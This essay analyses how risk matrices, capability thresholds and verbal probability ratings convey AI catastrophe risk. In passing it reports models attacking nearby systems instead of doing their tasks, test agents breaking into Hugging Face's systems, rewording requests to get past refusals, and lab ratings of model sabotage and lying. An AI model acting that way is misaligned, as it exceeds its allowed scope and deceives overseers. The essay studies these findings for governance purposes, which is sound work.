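Cox's argument starts from three modest requirements. Weak consistency requires every risk in a red cell to have a higher expected loss than every risk in a green cell. Between-ness requires a risk that gradually becomes more likely and more severe to pass through an intermediate colour between green and red. Consistent colouring requires equal risks to have the same colour, though Cox demands this only for red and green because no grid can achieve it everywhere.

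These requirements rule out most colour schemes. Suppose both axes run from 0 to 1 and a green cell sits directly to the left of a red one, with the boundary at an impact of 0.5. A risk with a likelihood of 0.5 and an impact of 0.49 is green, with an expected loss of 0.245. A risk with a likelihood of 0.1 and an impact of 0.51 is red, with an expected loss of only 0.051. The risk with the larger expected loss therefore gets the lower rating. This reversal can happen at any edge between a green cell and a red one, because points with equal expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, while the edges of cells are vertical or horizontal. A consistent grid therefore needs at least three colours, with no red cell next to a green one.

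Cox proved that if a matrix meets all three requirements, its left column and bottom row must be entirely green, and the second column from the left and second row from the bottom cannot contain red. A three-by-three grid with three colours therefore has only one possible scheme, with five green cells, three yellow and one red.

If the bottom row is green, every event in the lowest likelihood band is green however many people it would kill, which is awkward for anyone worried about catastrophes. But the band extends down to zero, so a single cell can hold very different risks. On the British grid with one-year figures, C's cell could also hold an event that kills a million people with a probability of 1 in a trillion, or one that kills a billion people with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is one millionth of a death a year for the first event and a million deaths a year for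 the second. It would be absurd to colour the first event red or the second green.

A risk matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls range compression. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Often the other pairs can't be ranked from the grid alone, rather than being ranked wrongly, because the two hazards have the same rating or their cells cover overlapping ranges of expected loss.

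### When a coin would do better

A matrix can be worse than uninformative if the more severe events are also the less likely ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's example, which uses a two-by-two grid. A hazard is low risk if both its frequency and its severity are low, high risk if both are high, and medium risk otherwise. Suppose that the two are linked by

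frequency = 0.75 − severity,

and that "high" means above 0.5 on either axis. A hazard with a severity of 0.375 also has a frequency of 0.375. The grid rates it low, and its expected loss is 0.141. A hazard with a severity of 0.65 has a frequency of 0.1. The grid rates it medium, but its expected loss is only 0.065. In fact, every hazard rated low has an expected loss of at least 0.125, and every hazard rated medium has less than that. Someone who used the ratings to choose the larger of a low and a medium risk would be wrong every time, while someone who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

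Such a link between likelihood and severity is common. Small accidents usually outnumber large ones, and safety rules make the worst accidents rarer. The illustrative case has the same pattern.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested for the problem in real data on 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse ranking), but the matrix still separated its low risks from its medium ones correctly. It produced a wrong ranking only after the researchers added four invented hazards, taken from a curve fitted to the real ones. The matrix rated two of the invented hazards medium, although their calculated risk was much smaller than that of a real virus it rated low.

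That is weak evidence that matrices often do worse than chance in practice, particularly because none of the real infections reached the grid's higher risk levels. The evidence of range compression was much stronger. Real infections in green cells had calculated risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, even though the grid already had six frequency bands.

### How the scoring changes the order

Multiplying scores adds further problems. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed 30 oil and gas papers that recommended matrices as good practice. They found that 25 gave higher scores to worse outcomes and five did the opposite, with 1 as the worst score. The choice of convention can reverse the ranking of risks.

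Thomas and colleagues use the example of a drilling project with three possible accidents. The expected losses in the table are based on typical costs of 3 million, 12.5 million and 50 million dollars, which they chose for part of their analysis.

| Accident | Cost | Probability | Expected loss | Product if 6 is worst | Product if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | $1–5 million | 40% | $1.2 million | 20 (ranks first) | 6 (ranks second) |
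| Loss of well control | $5–20 million | 10% | $1.25 million | 15 (second) | 8 (third) |
| Blowout | Over $20 million | 5% | $2.5 million | 12 (third) | 5 (first) |

The company would deal with the blowout, which has the largest expected loss, last on the usual scale and first on the reversed one. Reversing the scale also changes the ranking in the illustrative case, even though the events stay the same. If 1 marks the worst band, A's one-year product becomes 12 and the products for B and C become 5. A lower product now means a worse risk, so A falls from first place to last.

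The ranking can also depend on how wide the bands are. Thomas and colleagues varied the width along one axis at a time, with scores running in each direction, and the width affected the ranking in three of the four set-ups. They also point out that the top band for cost covers everything over 20 million dollars, so a 20-million-dollar accident would count the same as a 50-billion-dollar one, which is about the size of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico.

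A company that pays for safeguards according to how far they move a point on the grid can waste a lot of money. On the one-year British bands, a safeguard that cut A's probability from 2% to 0.9% would move A down a band. At 10 million dollars per life, it would be worth 1.1 million dollars a year. A safeguard that cut C's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million would be worth 90 million dollars a year but would not move C's point. Cox concluded more generally that a company cannot use a matrix's categories to divide a safety budget efficiently.

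### Do people understand the grid?

Until recently there were almost no experiments on how people read risk matrices. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two, with hypotheses registered in advance and 2,699 participants in total, recruited to match the British population by age and sex. Participants saw imaginary flood risks, labelled only A and B, with likelihood bands taken from the National Risk Register.

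In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either a short text or one of three matrices. One had ordinary rectangular cells, one had square cells, and one had cells that grew larger towards the likely and severe corner. Everyone answered eight basic questions, such as how likely a risk was, and 18 harder ones that required comparing risks. One of the harder questions asked which risk's likelihood had been reduced the most, which people could answer only if they remembered that the bands get wider.

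Most people could read the grid, and every group averaged between 6.5 and 6.8 out of 8 on the basic questions. The comparison questions were much harder. The average scores out of 18 were 7.75 for the matrix with growing cells, 7.60 for the ordinary matrix, 7.21 for text and 7.20 for the matrix with square cells. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than text, and the gain was small.

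The second experiment, with 1,273 different people, also varied the labels on the scales. Some people saw the bands numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times as large as the one before. They also varied whether the explanation of the bands appeared in a separate key or within the matrix or text. The average scores on the 18 comparison questions were as follows.

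| Labels and explanation | Ordinary matrix | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5, built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625, separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625, built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

The labels made by far the biggest difference. People averaged 10.39 with the fivefold labels and 7.61 with the ordinary ones. The effect size (Cohen's f) was 0.41, where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.4 large. Some of the gain came from questions such as "How many times more likely is risk A than risk B?", which people could answer almost directly from the fivefold labels, but without those questions the effect size was still 0.34. The fivefold labels did slightly worse on the basic questions, perhaps because they were unfamiliar.

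The choice between a matrix and text mattered much less than the choice of labels. Its effect size on the comparison questions was 0.09, and no two formats differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. When they added the basic questions to the score, people averaged 13.99 and 14.26 out of 24 with the two matrices, against 12.90 with text. Building the explanation into the display seemed to help with the matrices but hurt with the text, where it made the sentences long and dense. People scored higher with text that used fivefold labels and a separate key than with any matrix labeled 1 to 5. An official choosing between redesigning the grid and renumbering it should therefore renumber it first.

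Sutherland and colleagues also asked people whether a city should spend money to reduce a flood's likelihood by one band or its impact by one band, at the same cost. If each band is a fivefold step, the two options reduce expected loss by the same proportion. On a scale from −1 (always likelihood) to 1 (always impact), the average was 0.09, equivalent to choosing impact about 55% of the time. This preference was statistically clear but slight, and the shape of the cells made no difference. The result gives little reason to worry that matrices push people strongly towards one kind of safeguard.

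These results may not carry over to AI, because the participants were members of the public who saw one or two risks at a time, while a board may see dozens. People with experience of matrices may also respond differently. In the first experiment, the design made no detectable difference to them, but there were few of them. The researchers didn't test colours. The lowest likelihood band covered everything below 0.2%, so no question could test whether people distinguished 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. Even with the best design, participants averaged only 61% of the marks.

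### The case for using them anyway

Defenders of matrices say filling one in makes people talk about what could go wrong. Vatanpour and colleagues think this is valuable, provided that the result informs a decision but doesn't determine it. Even Thomas and colleagues, who want the oil industry to stop using matrices, concede in a footnote that using one may be better than doing nothing, because any method that gets people discussing risks will help. But they knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. People in a workshop could also have the same conversation while filling in a table of probabilities and losses.

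Matrices also need little data, which makes them attractive for AI. An expert who could not defend 1 in 100,000 as the probability of C might be quite sure that it was below 0.2%. But the expert can be sure only because the band is so wide. C would stay in the same cell even if its yearly probability rose almost 200-fold, which would raise its expected loss from 10 deaths a year to nearly 2,000. Near the edge of a band, a matrix is no easier to use than a number. Someone who thinks a risk has a likelihood of about 1% must still decide which side of the line it falls on.

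The most obvious advantage of a risk matrix over words and single numbers is that it can show many risks at once. The British grid fits 95 risks on a page, and a reader can find those that are both likely and catastrophic, such as a pandemic, in seconds. Matrices work less well for adding risks up. According to the international standard on risk assessment techniques, users cannot say how many low risks amount to a medium one. A developer could divide a 1% chance of catastrophe into ten scenarios of 0.1% each, and all ten would fall into the lowest band. Value at risk has the same weakness when a developer assesses threats separately.

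Some of the faults can be repaired. In Alberta, water suppliers score frequency and consequence numerically, and a formula that multiplies the scores determines where each risk goes on the grid. Vatanpour and colleagues think this probably avoids worse-than-random rankings. Using labels that increase fivefold at each level also helps in the illustrative case. With one-year figures, A scores 25 × 5 = 125, while B and C each score 1 × 625 = 625, so A no longer outranks them. B and C still tie because they are in the same cell.

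To separate B and C, the grid needs more bands at its far ends. If the fivefold steps continued until C was no longer in an open-ended likelihood band and its death toll had a band of its own, the grid would have nine rows and nine columns. The products for A, B and C would then be in the ratio 1 to 5 to 25. Their expected deaths are in the ratio 1 to 10 to 50, so the grid would put them in the right order but understate the differences. However, someone would have to judge whether C's probability is nearer to 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000, a difficult estimate that the smaller grid doesn't require.

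*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses 24 faults in how people define and use risk matrices, and recommends replacing the matrices with fully quantitative methods. For AI, the numbers would still come largely from judgment, but turning estimates of deaths and probability into two scores from 1 to 5 deprives a board of information. The simplest fix is to print those estimates and the expected loss beside each point, and use the grid only as an index to them.

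### Scorecards for AI

AI developers have used graded scales that look like matrices but work differently. In December 2023 OpenAI published a first version of its safety framework, which rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each of several risk categories. Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) described this as a matrix approach. OpenAI would grade each category twice, before and after adding safeguards.

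Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if every score was high or below. OpenAI could therefore keep developing a model that scored high in any category, but no higher, without being allowed to release it.

Scoring the model twice let executives compare the danger with and without safeguards, which they can't do with a single point on a risk matrix. But the scorecard had no separate scale for likelihood. The grades mainly described what a model could do, such as how much it could help someone build a weapon. Two models with the same grade could therefore carry very different risks if one had a thousand users and the other had a hundred million.

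OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 dropped the low and medium grades and kept high and critical as capability thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI still permits developers to use likelihood-impact grids. A developer that used the British bands with one-year probabilities would put a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance in the same cell as one with a 1 in 100 million chance.

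## What does a capability threshold say about the chance of harm?

A capability threshold, like the grades on OpenAI's 2023 scorecard, describes what a model can do, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. It doesn't give the probability that anyone will make the weapon or the number of people who would die. Two models that meet the same threshold can therefore differ a hundredfold in risk, and a model that falls short of it can be more dangerous than one that meets it.

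### From computing power to harm

Some rules use a simpler measure, the amount of computation that went into training the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues call such a limit a compute threshold. A developer can forecast training compute before training starts, but it is a poor guide to what the finished model can do, partly because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which compute triples and algorithms also become three times as efficient. The combined effect is a ninefold increase, but a regulator who counted operations would see only the tripling. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

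Tests of a model's abilities get closer to the harm, but several steps remain. Suppose event C in the illustrative case, which kills a million people, would come from a terrorist group that uses a model to make a biological weapon. Its yearly probability is then roughly

N × s × q × d,

where N is the number of groups that seriously try in a year, s is the chance that a group gets past the model's safeguards, q is the chance that it can then make and release the weapon, and d is the chance that vaccines, quarantines and hospitals fail to contain the outbreak before it kills a million people. A capability threshold concerns only q.

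Multiplying two groups a year by a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, a 5% chance of making the weapon and a 1% chance that containment fails gives 1 in 100,000, which is the probability of C. The table varies the chances of getting past the safeguards and of making the weapon, and keeps the other two numbers fixed. It assumes that the threshold is just under a 5% chance of making the weapon and that the groups would have no chance of making it without a model.

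| Model | Chance of getting past safeguards | Chance of making the weapon | Yearly probability | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold, no special safeguards | 100% | 4% | 1 in 1,250 | 800 |
| Just above it, strong safeguards | 1% | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Far above it, same safeguards | 1% | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Just above it, anyone can download the model | 100% | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

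The last three models have all crossed the threshold, but the expected deaths from them range from 10 to 1,000 a year. The model just below the threshold causes 80 times as many expected deaths as the one just above, because crossing it prompts the developer to add safeguards. Developers can reduce this problem by adding safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, as Google does with some of its safeguards.

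### One danger, several lines

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have thresholds for biological weapons but describe them differently. The table lists the main thresholds in force under Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026).

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | Operative words | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
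| Anthropic, known types of weapon | People with a basic technical background | "significantly help" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, new types of weapon | A well-funded team | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | People with basic relevant training | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google, uplift level 1 | Groups with low to medium resources | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No generative AI |

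Google's wording comes closest to a statement of risk because it refers to expected harm, which combines probability with severity. But Google doesn't say how much additional expected harm is enough to meet the threshold. The other developers leave a similar judgment open by using words such as "significantly" and "meaningful".

The severity of the harm also varies between companies. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions of people. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths. Event B, with 2,000 deaths, would meet OpenAI's definition but would be far less deadly than COVID-19.

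The companies' thresholds differ even more for cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for them, OpenAI's has two, and Google's has one, for models that give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. A minister who compared lists of crossed thresholds might think that OpenAI's models were dangerous in this area and Anthropic's were not, when Anthropic has no separate cyberattack threshold to cross.

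Developers can reply that a threshold only triggers a further assessment, which covers the factors the threshold leaves out. Under Google's framework, for example, once a model reaches a threshold, the company assesses the remaining risk by considering how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. It also considers whether rivals already offer an equally capable model with weaker protections, in which case its own release may add little risk. That is reasonable for one company, but several companies could each use the others' models to justify releasing their own.

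In April 2026 Google added a lower set of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for significant harms that fall short of severe. These should make people less likely to treat everything below the main threshold as safe. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the change but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability. A minister who hears only that a model has reached a level learns nothing about the second assessment, which contains most of the information about risk.

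### Limits on how often a model misbehaves

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried something that looks more like a probability. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 set limits on how often a model could misbehave in tests. Before release, a model had to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. It also had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information about biological and chemical weapons.

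These limits are easy to check, but they are shares of test questions. Turning them into a yearly probability of catastrophe requires knowing how many people ask, how often they try again and what they could do with an answer. If a model answered 5% of dangerous requests at random, someone who reworded a request 50 times would have a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. Real refusals aren't random, so a 5% rate could also mean that the model always answers one kind of question in 20 and refuses the rest. That would be very dangerous if those questions were about the hardest step in making a weapon, and almost harmless if they were about something in any textbook.

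A limit on how often a model lies is even less directly related to harm. Most lies in a test are trivial, but a single lie about whether the model had tampered with a safety experiment could matter a great deal. In the formula above, a measured rate is best used as evidence about s, the chance of getting past the safeguards. The other three terms have to be estimated from other evidence.

### Starting from the harm

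Koessler and colleagues propose that developers begin with a risk threshold. For example, a company might decide that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Such a limit directly concerns harm, which is what people care about. It also applies the same standard to different dangers, so a company can spend its safety budget more consistently, and it lets engineers replace one safeguard with a better one. Perhaps most importantly, a company that sets the limit in advance will find it harder to rationalize whatever risk the finished model poses.

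The main objection is that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. A company that must keep its estimated risk below a limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. And someone has to decide how many expected deaths a model's benefits can justify, and companies would understandably rather not do that in public.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise. Developers should set a limit on risk, model how an AI could cause the harm, and work out which abilities would raise the risk above the limit and which safeguards would bring it back below. They should then base most decisions on tests for those abilities, because testing is easier than estimating the risk each time. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to decide which safety measures a plant needs. Koessler and colleagues would also let risk estimates inform decisions directly, but not determine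 them until the estimates improve.

The formula shows how this would work with the limit from the first section, a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing a million people. The assumptions are still two groups a year and a 1% chance that containment fails. To stay within the limit without safeguards, the model can give each group at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of making the weapon. If safeguards stop 99% of groups, the model can give those that get past them up to a 1 in 200 chance. If it gives them a 1 in 20 chance, the safeguards must stop at least 99.9% of groups.

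Nobody has a test that can tell a 1 in 20,000 chance from a 1 in 2,000 chance. If 20 groups tried each year instead of two, every figure would also have to be ten times stricter. These are serious problems for deriving an exact threshold. But a developer who skips the calculation and writes "significantly help" still has to make assumptions about how many groups would try and how well they would do. Doing the calculation makes those assumptions explicit, so others can dispute them.

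None of the three developers' frameworks derives its capability thresholds from a published numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe. Google follows part of this procedure by tracing the main ways a model could cause severe harm and setting each threshold at the minimum abilities the model would need. Anthropic says it is too early to specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that a model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, which is a qualitative limit on risk.

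### What OpenAI learned about Astra

OpenAI's decision to rate Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks is a good test of how a threshold can help a company's leaders. A model can reach that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

The evidence came from automated tests and from experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can build attacks on known flaws. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI made another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, which runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws. With experts, it built an attack that could take control of a computer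 when its browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's access to full control.

This gave OpenAI's leaders definite information about the model, and the framework set out what had to follow. Under OpenAI's rules, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development as well. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the August pause covered work on Astra that didn't meet the company's new security requirements, and OpenAI also began monitoring all the model's uses of software tools. OpenAI took these steps 25 days before it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. The best argument for capability thresholds is that nobody first had to agree on the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack, which could have taken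 much longer.

The threshold was much less help with the next decision, whether the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI judged that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" but gave no figure for the remaining risk. It did publish some evidence about the safeguards, including tests designed to trick the models into helping with attacks, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks to see whether they would attack nearby systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests where the task was to develop attacks, while Astra never did.

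The improvement is large, but neither result measures the chance of a disaster. OpenAI has other defences besides the model's refusals, so not all of the 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse would become attacks. How reassuring it is to see no attempts also depends on the number of tests. A model that misbehaved 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making no attempts in 300 independent tests.

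OpenAI's leaders also had to consider what defenders would do. Astra's ability to find flaws helps people repair software as well as attack it, and OpenAI was reporting the two new V8 flaws so that Chrome's developers could fix them. If defenders used the model faster than attackers did, a more capable model could even lower the total damage, but it would be rated Critical whether the damage rose or fell. To give defenders an advantage, OpenAI planned to widen access to Astra's full cyber abilities for defensive work after the first small group of testers.

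According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which models learn by trial and error, until 28 August. In the cost-loss rule, these are part of K, the cost of the safeguards. OpenAI gave no estimate of how much the safeguards reduced pL, the expected loss, so outsiders cannot tell from this whether it spent too little or too much.

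Knowing which side of a threshold a model is on can give a misleading idea of the chance of harm, as an earlier incident shows. Before OpenAI rated Astra, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but the model was below the highest threshold and running without an important safeguard, much like the first model in the table of invented examples.

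OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The eventual aim is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case must address the safeguards and the setting as well as the model's abilities, so it can cover much of what a capability threshold leaves out.

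### When the line moves

A threshold only binds a company if the company can't change it whenever a model gets close. Anthropic revised two important thresholds in 2026. Its reasons were defensible, but the changes made both thresholds harder for a model to cross.

One capability threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic worries that a model good at this work could help build a better one, and so on, faster than anyone could make the results safe. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of its policy, with a new threshold that referred to compressing two years of progress into one.

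Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic said it meant the rate of improvement. That test is harder to meet, because twice as much research doesn't necessarily bring twice as much progress.

The July version also dealt with the case where AI only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose AI models have been improving ninefold a year, and that human researchers, who are running out of easy ideas, could now manage only a threefold improvement alone. If AI tools bring the total back up to ninefold, they have doubled the rate of progress from what it would have been, since a threefold improvement twice over is ninefold. Under the July wording, this doesn't cross the threshold, because the overall pace hasn't changed. Progress would have to reach something like 81-fold a year, with AI plausibly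 responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch runaway acceleration, and argued that a constant pace need not lead to it. It admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

In May, Anthropic also revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to fit the danger it had in mind more closely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that the new version covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help. He thinks the new wording on AI research is acceptable, though harder to follow. His larger complaint is that he now expects Anthropic or another leading developer to change a line, or find some other way around it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. These policies were originally meant to settle in advance what a company would do if a model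 had a given capability. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax a bad rule, but he wants them to need much stronger reasons when a release is pending, and to tolerate some real drawbacks from rules they now think are mistaken.

He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed a threshold, and he credits both Anthropic and OpenAI with good recent decisions about releases. But if a company's judgment determines what happens in either case, an outsider can learn less from the written threshold than it seems.

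Anthropic's reply that the early wording was poor is convincing for the April change, because the old sentence had two meanings. It is less reassuring about the whole series of changes, because a company that writes its own rules can nearly always find a sensible reason to narrow them. It would help if an independent body had to approve changes before they took effect, and if the old wording still applied to any model already in testing.

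Anthropic later announced that it had met the research threshold, which makes it harder to accuse the company of simple evasion. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the announcement came in a stock-market filing on 10 November. Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the company had said in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. But officials who read only the filing would get a very different impression from those who read only the report.

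Crossing a capability threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it used to. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the old policy tied each capability level to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes no unconditional promise to do the latter. Anthropic argues that the world may end up less safe if careful companies stop while careless ones continue. That may be right, but a minister who learns that Anthropic has crossed a threshold can now infer less about what the company will do next than in 2025.

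A model can cross a capability threshold while the risk of catastrophe is still low, because the threshold is an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. METR also thought the models might plausibly have crossed the research threshold already. Someone who treats the threshold as a measure of present danger will be too alarmed when a model crosses it, and may be too relaxed until then.

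### How a line changes judgment

Dividing a scale into categories can change how people see what is on it. In *Classification and Quantitative Judgement*, Tajfel and Wilkes (1963) asked people to estimate the lengths of eight lines, each about 5% longer than the last. For some people, the four shorter lines were always labelled A and the four longer ones B. These people exaggerated the difference between the longest A and the shortest B, compared with people who saw no letters or saw them in random order. There was much less evidence that the labels made lines within a group look more alike.

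*On the Role of Familiarity with Units of Measurement in Categorical Accentuation* (Corneille, Klein and colleagues, 2002) repeated the experiment with Belgians and Americans, who estimated the lengths in centimetres or inches. The labels distorted estimates more when people used the unit they knew less well. This may matter for AI, because few ministers have a feel for what a score on a hacking test means. They are likely to rely heavily on whether the specialist says the model is High or Critical.

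The effect also appears when people judge danger. In *Border Bias*, Mishra and Mishra (2010) asked Americans about the risk to a home from disasters such as earthquakes. People thought the risk was greater when the disaster was in the same state as the home than when it was equally far away in another state, although state borders don't affect how earthquakes spread. A darker border on the map strengthened the effect.

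None of these experiments used AI thresholds. If leaders react similarly, they will see too large a difference between a model just below Critical and one just above it. They may also pay too little attention to improvements within the Critical level. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so a model ten times as capable as Astra would get the same rating. The exaggerated difference might push a slow company to act when a model crosses the threshold, so the mistake would be less harmful then than in the months before or after.

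Researchers could fairly easily test whether a threshold distorts officials' judgment. They could give officials the scores and safeguards of several pairs of models, show the threshold to only half of them, and ask everyone how much they would pay to reduce the risk from each model. If the threshold does distort judgment, officials who see it should offer much more for a model just above it than for a nearly identical one just below, while officials who don't see it should offer about the same for both.

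## What do readers understand by "very low" risk?

A company that releases a model after adding safeguards has to state how much risk remains. Developers have mostly done so with verbal probabilities, which are likelihoods given in words. Experiments show that people can agree on a phrase while having very different probabilities in mind.

### Anthropic's ratings

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company rated four threats from its models, taking its safeguards into account.

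| Threat | Rating |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Models automate research and development | "Very low" |
| Someone makes a known type of chemical or biological weapon | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Someone makes a new type of chemical or biological weapon | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

Anthropic's summary gives no percentage for any of these ratings and no period over which they apply. Anthropic expected to publish a new report every three to six months, so "very low" might describe only the risk before the next report. A 1% chance of catastrophe over six months is a risk of about 2% a year, while a 1% chance over ten years is about 0.1% a year, or 20 times lower.

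It is also unclear what the ratings measure. For each threat, Anthropic set out to assess how much risk its own models add to the risk from other developers' models, and how much risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. These amounts could be very different, but the summary gives only one rating per threat. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain sense, for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and doesn't give a number of deaths.

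According to a footnote, Anthropic was most concerned about sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. This is the closest the discussion of sabotage comes to giving a number. An increase of half would add 1 in 200,000 if the likelihood started at 1 in 100,000 a year, and 1 in 200 if it started at 1 in 100.

Anthropic described two situations that readers can compare with the present one, which helps a little. It would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not do complex technical work reliably and people closely reviewed everything the models did. It would consider such harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight.

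The company had used similar words before. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's review (2025), Anthropic meant that its models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, but "significant" is also vague.

### From "very low" to "low"

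Anthropic's August *Risk Report* raised the company's rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low". This category covers models that deliberately act in ways a reasonable person would object to, but not honest mistakes. It is roughly the threat that Anthropic called sabotage in February.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its risk rating. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating but raised it because of increased uncertainty. An instance of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had asked to review a draft, wrote that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

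So Anthropic's best estimate may not have changed much. In February it stated its estimate and its uncertainty separately, calling the risk from new weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August it raised the rating itself to account for its uncertainty, so someone comparing the two ratings for misalignment could not tell whether the danger had grown or Anthropic had become less sure of its size.

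Mowshowitz is inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium", but doesn't think the terms "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. He and Anthropic might therefore disagree about the probability of a catastrophe, or they might agree on the probability and disagree about what to call it.

Anthropic also revised one of February's weapons ratings from "very low" to "low" after discovering that, for eleven months, its filters against biological weapons had not covered some contractors' conversations with its models. It found no clearly concerning misuse and thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk. Anthropic was candid about the correction, but readers can't tell from it whether the risk estimate rose slightly or tenfold.

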